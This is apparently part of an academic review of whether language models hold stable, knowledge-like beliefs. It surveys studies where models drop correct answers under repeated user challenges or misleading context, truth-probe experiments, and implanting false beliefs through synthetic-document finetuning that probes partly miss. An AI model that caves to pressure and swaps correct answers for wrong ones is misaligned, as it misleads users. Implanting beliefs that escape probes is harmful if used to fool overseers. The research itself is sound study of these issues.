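Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used 700 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and general knowledge. Whenever a model answered correctly, they challenged it eight times in a row, in random order. The challenges included "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim to be an expert and two messages that proposed a particular wrong answer. Their counts give the share of correct answers that each model kept through all eight rounds:

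| Model | Correct answers at the start | Kept in all eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 95% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 94% |
| Grok-3 | 597 | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 87% |
| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 86% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 640 | 84% |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 60% |
| Claude-4.5 | 664 | 48% |

Claude-4.5 had the most correct answers at the start and kept the smallest share of them. Many of the losses were temporary, and the most common pattern in every model was to give up the correct answer for at least two rounds and then return to it. Even a temporary loss would fail the stability definition. But Li and colleagues used the models' default settings, under which answers vary at random, so some of these changes may have been unrelated to the challenges.

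A model's response to one challenge also poorly predicts its response to the next. *Beyond Social Pressure*, a 2026 paper, compares four models under repeated challenge. Nemotron 3 Super gave in to the first challenge least often, 23.6 per cent of the time, but when a counter-argument followed, its answers got worse in 31.6 per cent of cases. Mistral Small recovered in about half of cases.

### False documents

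A false document is a harder test of a belief than a doubtful user is, because it offers a specific alternative. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, measured the effect with 959 multiple-choice questions, many of them about minimum wages in American states. One of the five options was always "insufficient information". They tested six fairly small open-weight models and tracked only the questions each model had answered correctly without context, between 388 and 512 per model.

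They then asked each question again with one false sentence added, such as a wrong figure for the state and date in the question. The models kept only 18 per cent of their correct answers, and in 75 per cent of cases they switched to the answer in the false sentence.

Larger models do somewhat better, at least on some subjects. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) reports how models answered questions about public companies when given false but coherent passages as context. On founding years, GPT-5 gave up between 60 and 66 per cent of its previously correct answers in the groups of questions with reported figures. The only figure reported for Claude Sonnet 4 is 79 per cent.

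Other results look worse but are harder to interpret. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) covers 2,350 answers that small Qwen, Phi and Llama models gave after reading a false passage. About 60 per cent repeated the passage's false answer, and only 4 per cent gave the correct one from memory. But the models may never have known many of the correct answers, so the 4 per cent does not measure how often they keep an answer they know.

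Giving up an answer after reading a document can also be reasonable, because the document may be more recent than the model's training data, or its author may know more about the company. These experiments do not test stability directly. Researchers invented the false passages, so the results bear only on Das's weaker condition, that a knower could not easily have lost her belief.

### Long conversations and reading

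Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested the effect of context that builds up during ordinary use by asking models for their views before and after they debated, read or did research. GPT-5 changed its stated view in 54.7 per cent of cases after ten rounds of debate with another model, and in 72.7 per cent when the other model instead tried to persuade it by supplying relevant information. Reading had less effect. The largest change was in Grok 4, which shifted in 27.2 per cent of cases after reading political texts of up to 80,000 words.

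None of these questions has an agreed factual answer. The debates were about moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests, while the reading tests used 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control and abortion. Stable true belief requires a true answer to believe, and changing one's mind about gun control is often the purpose of reading a book on it. So these figures do not show that the models would give up facts as readily.

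One of their findings does matter for facts, because it concerns why the views changed. Geng and colleagues replaced the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic with a placeholder. On the ten topics they used for this check, Grok 4 changed its view in 90 per cent of cases, both with the full conservative texts and with 200 of the most relevant sentences removed. The overall slant of the texts, rather than any particular claim about the topic, seems to have changed the model's views. If its answers to factual questions changed in the same way, a tester who added one sentence at a time would miss much of the instability.

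Most of the evidence on long conversations about factual matters concerns tasks. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that a neutral clarification that changed neither the task nor the correct answer lowered the accuracy of eight models by 4.43 percentage points. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 were at least 85 per cent accurate on programming in every kind of multi-turn conversation. These tasks depend on keeping track of instructions, so a wrong result does not necessarily mean that the model has lost a belief.

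### Adding only truths

The other half of MisleadQA is the closest test of the stability definition. Wang and colleagues also asked each question with one *true* sentence added, about a different time, place or person. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, the sentence might correctly give the figure for 1 January 2016. They matched each true sentence to the false one, so that both pointed to the same wrong option.

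| What was in the context | Share of correct answers the models kept |
|---|---|
| The true sentence about another case | 57% |
| The false sentence | 18% |
| The true sentence and the correct answer | 99% |
| The false sentence and the correct answer | 77% |

When given only the true sentence, the models chose the wrong option that sentence pointed to in 29 per cent of cases and "insufficient information" in 12 per cent. Both answers count as losing the belief. OLMo-2-13B kept 26 per cent of its correct answers, and the other five models kept between 55 and 71 per cent.

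The 99 per cent in the third row is no evidence of stability, because the truth added there is the answer itself, and anyone who accepts what she learns will believe p on learning p. The result may look like a defence of the models because this one addition repaired nearly all the damage, which resembles Barker's proposal that a defeater should not count if a further truth can neutralise it.

Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. The models answered 48 per cent of the questions correctly on average. If a model picks at random among the four substantive options whenever it does not know, about a third of its correct answers would be lucky. Wang and colleagues checked for this by rearranging the options on 200 questions. Of the questions the models answered correctly in the first arrangement, they answered only 62 per cent correctly in all three. The true sentence led them to the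 wrong option in 18 per cent of these consistent cases, compared with 28 per cent for all the correct answers in the sample. Much of the apparent instability therefore came from answers that hardly amounted to beliefs.

*TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They wrote 1,000 questions about Iran in Farsi and English and paired each with a true but misleading hint. One question is which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. She was Swiss, but the hint describes his second marriage, to a German.

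In English, the hints reduced average accuracy from 48 to 23 per cent, and the Farsi results were similar. Shafiei and colleagues did not track the initially correct answers separately, but their averages imply that at most 47 per cent of those answers in English stayed correct. This maximum assumes that every answer that was correct with the hint was also correct without it. Because the researchers chose the hints to mislead, the results provide little evidence about the effect of a typical truth. They are still relevant to the stability definition, under which a belief is not knowledge if even one truth would undermine it.

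The models often didn't accept the hints as true. When asked about the hints separately in English, they labelled only 45 per cent of them true, and the rest false or uncertain. Yet they changed their answers more often after hints they had labelled false or uncertain than after hints they had labelled true. The definition concerns what an agent would believe on *learning* q, and a model that reads q without accepting it has arguably not learned it. Its change of answer is then not the kind of revision the definition describes.

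Truths can also lead a model to form a new false belief. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, used a language model to select and arrange true reports about public events so that they suggested a rumour. In one case, the posts mentioned a count of 13 people alongside reports of hostages in a Sydney café, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages. Twelve of the fourteen models tested accepted more than 65 per cent of the 1,090 rumours. The stability definition allows this, as it did when the truth about Nogot led the teacher to a false conclusion. These results concern beliefs that models gain, so they do not show how many correct beliefs models lose.

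Wang and colleagues report that few earlier studies had used true statements about the wrong case, and that none had compared them with matched false ones. Even less research has tested whether a model keeps a correct answer when given true statements about completely unrelated subjects.

### The model's own earlier answer

In the FlipFlop experiment, the model's first answer was still in its context when the user challenged it. In MisleadQA, the researchers sent every version of a question as a separate request, so the model had no access to its earlier answers. This difference matters because a model's earlier answer can strongly influence its next one.

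Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how much a model changes its answers after seeing another model's. They asked a model which of two latitudes was correct for a given city, then told it what a second model had answered and how often that model was right. The researchers had invented the second model, its answers and its accuracy. In some versions the first model could see its own earlier answer, and in others they had replaced it with "xx". They asked their main model, Gemma 3 12B, 2,000 questions in 36 versions each.

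When the advice disagreed with Gemma's first answer, the model changed its answer 39 per cent of the time if it could see the first answer and 85 per cent if it could not. With no advice and its first answer in view, it never changed. The model was not simply copying the answer it saw. In a separate test, it had to say which of two numbers was even. When the researchers presented a wrong answer as the model's own, it switched 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when the displayed answer really was its own.

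Seeing its first answer made Gemma more confident, although the answer gave it no new evidence about the city. This makes a belief more stable without making it better founded, as when Ana becomes stubborn about her seat. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that a model's earlier answers also influence its answers to later, different questions, in all 22 models it covers. Earlier answers can also make models less accurate. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), models did worse on maths problems when the details arrived piece by piece than when they received everything at once. They partly recovered when the researchers removed their earlier replies from the context.

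Kumaran and colleagues also compared Gemma with an ideal reasoner who updates by conditioning. Suppose that a model is 90 per cent confident in an answer and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. There are two ways this could have come about:

- The model is right and the adviser is wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.
- The model is wrong and the adviser is right, with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

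The probability that the model is right should therefore fall to 0.27/0.34, or about 79 per cent, so the model should keep its answer. Gemma, with its first answer hidden, usually changed its answer in this situation, and was more likely to keep it only when its confidence was above 96 per cent. Unless its confidence was above 77 per cent, it even tended to follow an adviser who was right half the time, which is no better than chance on a question with two options. On average, its confidence fell about 2.6 times as much as it should have when the advice disagreed, but rose by nearly the right amount when the advice agreed.

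Gemma's beliefs were therefore less stable than its confidence would justify. But these figures cover all its first answers, about a quarter of which were wrong, so they do not measure the share of *correct* answers it would have kept.

### Changing an answer and changing a belief

A person who says "You're right, it must be Barcelona" to end an argument may still believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Models may also change their answers to defer to the user, and if they do, the change is weak evidence about what they believe.

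If a model changed its answers only to please the user, it should change correct and wrong ones about equally often. In the FlipFlop results, GPT-4 changed its wrong answers three times as often as its correct ones, which suggests that its own uncertainty played a part. Claude 1.3 changed 71 per cent of its wrong answers and 60 per cent of its correct ones, which looks much more like deference.

A more direct method compares a model's final answer with the reasoning it wrote just before. A second study by Li, Krishnan and Padman, *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), again challenged correct answers eight times and examined the first point where the answer became wrong. On the general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B changed 12 per cent of its answers when it reasoned first. In about half of these changes, the reasoning still reached the correct answer, so the reasoning itself moved away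 from it on at most about 6 per cent of the questions.

When the researchers switched the reasoning mode off, the model changed 30 per cent of its answers, and in only 13 per cent of these cases did the text before the answer still support the correct one. GPT-OSS-20B, another model with a separate reasoning stage, had results close to Qwen's. Written reasoning is not a perfect record of belief either, but it is odd to say that a model has stopped believing something it has just argued for.

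Deference doesn't explain all of these mismatches. In one example, Qwen has answered a question about where in the body tonsillar tissue lies, and the user asks only "Are you sure?" Qwen reasons its way back to the correct option, C, but then answers D, which the user never suggested. This looks more like a slip between the reasoning and the answer than an attempt to please the user.

Some other experiments were designed to reduce the role of deference. Kumaran and colleagues attributed the advice to another model instead of the user, and Gemma followed it more often the more accurate they said the adviser was, which politeness alone would not explain. Geng and colleagues had models choose actions as well as state views. After persuasion, GPT-5's choices changed in 43.3 per cent of cases, far less often than its stated views, which would make sense if some of the stated changes were superficial.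 But Claude-4-Sonnet's choices changed more often than its stated views (37.8 per cent against 27.2 per cent), so choices are not simply a stricter measure of the same thing.

MisleadQA involves no user with an opinion, but its results may also depend on how models interpret the task. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction to answer only from context that applied to the question and otherwise to abstain. With the true sentence about another case, the share of correct answers fell from 57 to 7 per cent, because the models now mostly chose "insufficient information". The instruction changed when they should answer, not what they knew about minimum wages. The original test didn't say how to use the added sentence, and some models may have assumed that they should answer from it even if they remembered something else. The same doubt applies to *When Context Misleads* (2026),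 in which worked examples in the context follow a false rule. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered according to reality only 13.56 per cent of the time, but a model that continues a pattern of examples may be doing what it takes the user to want.

A better test would present the added truth as background, ask explicitly what is true all things considered, and include a decision that depends on the answer.

### How many correct answers would pass

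The share of correct answers that survive depends heavily on what one admits as further information:

| Further information | Models | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|
| The question "Are you sure?" | Ten models from 2023 | 75% |
| Eight challenges in a row | Nine reasoning models | 48% to 95% |
| One truth about another case | Six small open models | 57% |
| One true hint, chosen to mislead | Nine models, in English | At most 47% |
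| One false statement about the question | Six small open models | 18% |

The rows are not a ranking of difficulty, since the models and questions differ. The first two rows also benefit from leaving the model's earlier answer in view.

If every truth is admissible, the third and fourth rows give upper limits on the share of correct answers that could count as knowledge, because only one truth was tested per question. Both limits assume that a model that changes its answer has changed its belief. In MisleadQA, the true sentence led the models to the wrong option for about 18 per cent of the answers that did not depend on the order of the options, so the limit for those answers is about 82 per cent.

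Excluding truths about other cases would remove these failures, but it would be hard to justify because models are given such truths in ordinary use. For example, a search system that looks up California's minimum wage for one year can easily return the figure for another. Such truths therefore matter even for Das's weaker condition. Far more correct answers might pass if one admitted only truths that nobody had selected because they mislead, but none of these experiments chose its truths that way.

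## Whether internal representations of truth stay fixed

A model may still represent an answer as true after giving it up under pressure, or stick to an answer it no longer represents as true. A probe can help detect either case because it uses the model's internal activations instead of its words. But a probe's output can also change when only the wording or context has changed, and it is unclear how to interpret that change.

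### How a truth probe works

While a model processes a statement, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, at each word and at each of its successive layers. To train a probe, researchers give the model many statements that they know to be true or false and record the activations at one point, often the last word. They then look for weights w and a constant b that make the score

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

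positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights 2 and −1 and no constant. A statement with activations 3 and 1 would score 5, so the probe would class it as true. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) presents evidence that sufficiently large models represent truth in a way that a weighted sum like this can pick up.

The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations depend on everything the model has read so far. If a long conversation changed the two activations to 0 and 2, the same statement would score −2 and the probe would class it as false. Perhaps the model no longer believes the statement. Or perhaps the probe never measured belief, only something that went along with it in the training examples. Several controls help to decide between these readings:

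| Control | Expected if the probe measures belief | Expected if it measures something else |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new probe on the changed text | The new probe also fails to find the old belief | The new probe finds it |
| Test unrelated facts in the same context | Their verdicts stay the same | Their verdicts may change too |
| Tell the model to give wrong answers | The verdicts stay the same | The verdicts may follow the answers |
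| End the role the model was playing | The change lasts until there is a reason to revise | The change ends with the role |

### Reworded statements

Herrmann and Levinstein showed that probes trained on plain sentences did badly on sentences containing "not". In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used the first control to find out whether such failures come from the probe or from the model. They altered statements, then trained and tested probes on the altered text. If a probe trained this way still cannot separate true statements from false ones, its failure cannot be due to poor generalisation from the original wording.

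They tested ten models on four sets of statements and questions. Their alterations included typing errors, stray punctuation, negation, translation into French and Spanish, and the inverted word order of Yoda in *Star Wars*. They used a weighted sum, a small neural network that can detect more complicated patterns, and a third method in which they asked the model whether a statement was true and read off the probability of each answer.

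They measured how unusual a text was by its *perplexity*, which is high when the model gives low probabilities to the words that occur. If the model gave each of those words a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. They measured separation by the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, which would be 0.5 if the scores were guesses.

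On simple statements in their original wording, all three methods reached at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. Separation fell as perplexity rose for every method, set of questions and family of models. It started out better for questions that the model answered correctly in an ordinary test, but it fell about as fast.

When Haller and colleagues trained the neural-network probe on negated statements, however, it separated true from false about as well as it did for the original statements. The earlier failures with "not" therefore seem to have come from the probes rather than from the models' representations. Translation, by contrast, barely raised perplexity but reduced separation more than the other alterations did, though mistakes by the translation program could have caused some of the loss.

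New probes rule out one explanation for the losses but leave others. With enough typing errors, a model may not recognise which statement it is reading, just as Ana might not recognise a sentence about her train on a smudged notice, without having lost her belief about when it leaves. Misspellings also add no information, so these experiments do not test stability as defined. They do show that a change in wording alone can alter a probe's result, which makes it harder to use a probe for such a test.

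### Real, fictional and invented cities

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when someone treats statements that are neither true nor false as true. Some statements were familiar from fiction, such as "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean." Others used names made up by a program, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. The researchers tested 21 models on real cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

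In one half of the study, the researchers put 100 fictional or invented statements into the context and asked a model whether a real statement was true, false or neither. They then calculated the percentage of previously accepted true statements that the model no longer called true. For statements about cities, the median loss was 51 to 53 per cent after invented statements and 17 to 27 per cent after fictional ones. For statements about the meanings of words, it was 49 to 67 per cent after invented statements and 29 to 34 per cent after fictional ones.

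The statements that models gave up were often ambiguous, technical or obscure. One was that Lima is in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio. A model that has just read a hundred sentences about places that do not exist may also assume that an unfamiliar real place is invented too. This would be a reasonable guess about the kind of text it is reading, and it would make the model more likely to answer "neither".

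In the other half of the study, Dies and colleagues added nothing to the context. They retrained the probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true and checked whether it still classed the real ones as true. The losses were below 2 per cent for cities, below 4 per cent for medicines and below 8 per cent for words. The models' activations for the real statements were the same before and after, so only the probe's dividing line could move. The small losses show that this line is not very sensitive to the new labels, but they don't show whether the activations stay nearly fixed when context changes the models' answers.

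A later paper comes closer to measuring stability itself. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, start from Leitgeb's theory, on which a belief must remain probable enough given anything the believer has not ruled out. They turn this into a matter of degree:

stability of p = the share of other statements x, among those the model does not disbelieve, for which the probability of p given x stays above the threshold.

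A probe trained on sentences of the form "Given x, p" estimated the probability of p given x. The typical model's stability, averaged over its beliefs, was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. Leitgeb's condition would require a score of 1.

A statement's probability alone explained less than half the variation in its stability. This fits the earlier result that two people can share all their plain beliefs and still differ in what they would believe on learning something new. Dies and colleagues also compared pairs of beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, across 12 models and three subjects. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs moved more on average when a simulated user challenged them. But the difference was clearly above zero in only 11 combinations, and in one it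 clearly went the other way.

The scores also depend on the method of measurement. A second way of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked the beliefs similarly but gave scores much closer to 1. The threshold was the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classed as beliefs. Because the probe chooses between "true", "false" and "neither", this can be as low as one third, but Leitgeb's theory requires a threshold of at least one half. Reading "Given x, p" as a single sentence may also affect a model differently from first learning x and then considering p.

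### Representations that change during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how context affects activations. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and trained a probe on yes-or-no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave the model each question with both possible answers and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". Each word was correct half the time, so the probe could not succeed just by recognising one of them.

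Lampinen and colleagues first trained the probe only on questions with no earlier context. They then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe now classified false answers as true and true answers as false. This is not good evidence that the model had come to believe, for example, that sound travels through a vacuum. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the probe had instead learned to detect which answer would be appropriate, which is normally the true one.

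They therefore trained a second probe on examples from both ordinary and opposite-day contexts, so it had to find something that stayed the same when the answers were reversed. They applied this probe while Gemma processed two prewritten conversations. One was a published exchange with another model about whether that model was conscious. For the other, they had a language model write a script in which an AI model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god.

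The second probe's verdicts still reversed, but only for questions related to the conversation. On basic facts they stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | Correct with no earlier context | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts, chakras conversation | 99% | 95% |
| What the model is, chakras conversation | 90% | 63% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |
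| Basic facts, consciousness conversation | 99% | 95% |
| The model's consciousness | 86% | 36% |

The chakras conversation is the better test, because it is less clear which answers about a model's consciousness are true. A similar reversal occurred when Gemma wrote its own replies to the user's side of the consciousness conversation. Model size also seemed to matter. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma than in the 27B version, and the 4B version showed little change.

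The probe still classified basic facts as it had before, so the conversation had not simply broken it. But the model may not have changed its beliefs about chakras either. In another test, Gemma processed a script in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's classifications switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. This resembles an actor reading both parts of a dialogue more than a person changing their beliefs at every turn.

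Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the representations follow the role the model is playing. They also found that the representations changed much less after scripted exchanges in which a user asks for a science-fiction story and the reply is the story, including one about a language model becoming conscious. But that result fits both readings, because an agent that revised its beliefs according to the evidence would have no reason to revise them after a story it knew was fiction.

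Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompts to play historical figures changed a model's answers but had little effect on probe readings. In the chakras conversation, both the answers and the probe readings changed. A long conversation in which the model has apparently spoken as a believer may therefore affect its representations more than an instruction to play someone else. If a belief belongs to a persona, as Beckmann and Butlin suggest in one of their proposals, the reversal may mean that a different believer is now speaking and that no one has given up a belief.

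### Beliefs that researchers put in

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave models false beliefs and measured how deep these went, whereas the experiments so far start with a belief and try to dislodge it. The 24 false claims ranged from the plausible to the absurd. They included claims that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022, that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

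They compared three ways of implanting a claim, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest was to assert it persuasively in the instructions at the start of the context. The second, *mechanistic editing*, changes particular weights that link one idea to another. The third, *synthetic document finetuning*, trains the model further on tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents, written by another model, in which the claim is true.

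Slocum and colleagues then tested in three ways how deeply the model had absorbed the claim. They checked whether it used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They challenged the model by telling it that it had been trained on something false, asking it to find mistakes in a text that contained the claim, and having another model argue against it for four turns. Finally, they used a probe trained on ordinary facts to see whether the model represented the claim as true.

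| Method | Used in related tasks | Survived challenges | Probe classed it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the context | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Mechanistic editing | Rarely | Rarely | Less often |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually | Usually |

The absurd claims were the main exceptions for the synthetic documents. For instance, a model trained to believe the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Even when Qwen3-32B reasoned at greater length about six of the implanted claims, it changed its position during its reasoning in at most about 10 per cent of cases.

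The first row of the table matters most for interpreting probes. When the context contained only instructions, the probe classed the false claim as true and the corresponding truth as false. Yet the model often gave up the claim when challenged. This suggests that it had been going along with the instructions, although the probe result alone would indicate a change of belief.

For a stricter probe, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They trained the probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The training examples now included implanted falsehoods labelled as false, so the probe could learn any feature that distinguished them from true statements. It detected most of them, but among those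 implanted with synthetic documents, it missed all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five plausible claims about earlier events.

Detecting an implanted claim does not show that the model disbelieves it. The experiment included implanted truths to keep the probe from simply detecting which claims came from synthetic documents. But the documents for false claims used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement sounded. The model could register that a claim came from unusual text and still believe it, as a person can believe a fact they remember reading in an odd book.

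### Stable and false

A model's false belief that cakes bake at 450°F can survive four turns of argument and a long period of reflection. This is consistent with the stability definition, on which a false belief would not survive learning the truth. A model that reads that cakes bake at 350°F, argues back and keeps its belief has not learned the truth in the definition's sense.

Counting how many challenges a belief survives measures its stability, but a false belief can also be stable, so an experimenter must check separately whether the belief is true. Dies and colleagues make a similar point about their graded measure, noting that a wrong judgement that resisted all counterevidence would be highly stable but unreliable.

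If the model ranks possibilities by plausibility, Rott's theorem implies that its firmly held false belief about cakes also keeps it from knowing other things. For example, if it holds that belief more firmly than its belief that Oslo is in Norway, it does not know that Oslo is in Norway.

Stability did not depend much on good evidence either. Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a notice that it was false and had been written to mislead the model, but only belief in the absurd claims weakened. Making the people and institutions in the documents more or less credible also had little effect. If one of these claims had happened to be true, and no truth the model learned would have dislodged the belief, the formula would have counted it as knowledge, as it would the gambler's unshakeable belief in his dream.

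### Telling a belief from a role

Slocum and colleagues also tested pretence directly by telling a model to pretend that a claim was true. The model did well on simple questions about the claim but badly when they asked it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Models trained on synthetic documents did much better under scrutiny. They also trained the model on conversations that included instructions to pretend, and it no longer affirmed the claim when they removed those instructions. So a model can give the expected answers in a role during training without coming to believe them, and whether it still affirms a claim after the role ends is better evidence of belief than a probe's result during the role.

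Lampinen and colleagues tried something like this at the end of the chakras conversation. They added one exchange in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The probe's classifications moved a long way back towards the truth but did not recover completely. The model may have only partly left a role, or it may have begun to revise a belief, because the exchange gives a reason to doubt what came before. Any challenge that contains evidence leaves both explanations open, including the one in which Slocum and colleagues told models that they had been trained on something false. A cleaner control would end the role without commenting on whether the earlier claims were true.

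One can also alter the activations and see whether the answers change as expected. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the model's activations just before it answered, in a direction that normally made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same shift made "No" more likely, while after the consciousness conversation it had roughly the same effect as with no earlier context. This direction came from a different point in the text than the factuality probe did, so the experiment does not show whether the model uses the information that probe detects.

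The control that Haller and colleagues used would also help here. The factuality probe was trained on questions with no earlier context and on questions from opposite day, so a new probe trained on questions about chakras within the conversation might still separate the true answers from the false ones. That would show that the model had kept the information, but not which answers it believed, since an actor playing Hamlet also keeps the information that he is not a prince. To find out which answers the model believed, one would have to see which ones guide its choices after the conversation about chakras ends.

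## Whether models revise in the way the KK principle needs

Suppose a model would keep a correct answer no matter what truth it learned. By the stability definition, it would know that answer. But it might not know that it knew, like calm Ana, who misjudged her own reactions. The KK principle holds for a model only if the model meets further conditions, each of which experimenters can test.

| Condition | What it requires of the model | How to test it |
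|---|---|---|
| Orderly revision | It responds to all news as a single ranking would | Give it the same facts in different orders, or joined by "or" |
| Access to its own revisions | It knows what it would believe on learning q | Ask it to predict its answer after q, then supply q |
| Full belief | It believes that it knows whatever it believes | Ask whether it knows what it has asserted |

In the plausibility model, the other two conditions imply full belief. If a model asserts p and sincerely denies knowing it, either it fails one of those two conditions or its assertion expresses something weaker than full belief.

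### The same facts in a different order

An agent who learns q and then r sets aside the worlds where q is false, then those where r is false. The same worlds remain if she learns r first. So if a model's final beliefs depend on the order in which it learns q and r, it is not revising a single ranking in this way. This test works only for facts whose order carries no information. It would fail for "The train has moved to 8:50" and "The train is back at nine", because reversing them changes the final departure time. *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) builds the same restriction into its theory of order effects.

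Belief-R, the test introduced in *Belief Revision* (2024), gave models a new premise and checked whether they rightly kept or revised an earlier conclusion. It did not test whether the order of evidence matters, but several later experiments do. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) isolates order most cleanly, by putting one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten and filling the other places with the same neutral statements. In four of the model versions tested, including Qwen3 with and without reasoning, the evidence changed the stated probability more when it came first.

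Other experiments use conflicting documents. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models that read equal amounts of evidence for and against a claim were more likely to keep their original view if the supporting evidence came first. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that order generally affected reasoning models less than other models, and o3-mini least of all. These results are weaker evidence against a single ranking. When documents conflict, the model has to decide which to trust, and an agent who only partly trusts her sources can revise an ordinary ranking in ways that depend on order.

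Order can also change a model's probabilities without making it less accurate overall. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) covers 3,059 questions, each with 3 to 60 passages of evidence. The predictions of two small models varied with the order of the passages. Averaging over several orders improved the predictions, by about ten times as much for Qwen2.5-7B as for Llama-3.1-8B. But on 1,200 exam questions where only the order of the worked examples varied, averaging over 16 orders left Qwen's accuracy at about 70 per cent. Some individual answers may still have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

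Developers may be able to reduce the problem by penalising order effects in training. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that this made models more consistent across orders but worse in some other respects.

### Joining facts with "or"

Passing the order test would not show that a model revises its beliefs using a single ranking. Conditioning on probabilities doesn't depend on order either, and the KK principle can fail for someone who believes whatever is probable enough. Disjunctions help to distinguish revision by a ranking from conditioning on probabilities.

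If an agent revises its beliefs using a single plausibility ranking of worlds, and would still believe p if it learned q and also if it learned r, then it must still believe p if it learns "q or r". Each of the most plausible worlds where "q or r" is true is also one of the most plausible q-worlds or one of the most plausible r-worlds, and p is true in all of those.

Belief as high probability breaks this rule. Take twenty equally probable worlds, with p false in just two of them, and a threshold for belief of 0.9. Let q be true in one of those two worlds and in nine where p is true. Let r be true in the other and in the same nine. Then:

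- The probability of p is 18/20, or 0.9.
- Given q it is 9/10, and given r it is also 9/10.
- Given "q or r" it is 9/11, or about 0.82.

So the belief survives learning q and survives learning r, but not learning "q or r". This can happen only if q and r can both be true. Otherwise, the probability of p given "q or r" is a weighted average of its probabilities given q and given r, so it cannot fall below both.

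A model could fail this test and still satisfy the KK principle, as beliefs formed by Leitgeb's rule do. The proof for Leitgeb's rule used Rational Monotonicity. To test that property, one can check whether a model that still believes p after learning "q or r", and does not then rule out r, also still believes p after learning r alone. Nobody seems to have run either test on language models.

The closest published experiment tests whether the probability a model gives is the weighted average of the probabilities it gives when told more. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. They asked again with one more attribute of the patient filled in, and also asked how likely each value of that attribute was. If a model gives 30 per cent for patients who exercise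 and 50 per cent for those who do not, and thinks the two equally likely, it should give 40 per cent when it isn't told whether the patient exercises.

The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and no model was consistently best. But the KK principle does not require exact arithmetic, because saying 43 per cent instead of 40 may not affect what someone believes.

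### Updating by the rules of probability

Before researchers had much data on how models update, *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) asked what it would mean for a model to revise its beliefs rationally. It used an ideal agent who updates by conditioning as the standard for judging attempts to change a model's beliefs by altering its weights. It also listed twelve open problems, including when a model resembles a rational agent rather than a database or a simulator of many agents.

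Later results vary widely. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable pre-trained models come closer to conditioning. According to *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent* (2025), models' probabilities often got worse after the models received extra information. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes models that update roughly correctly early in a game and less well as it goes on.

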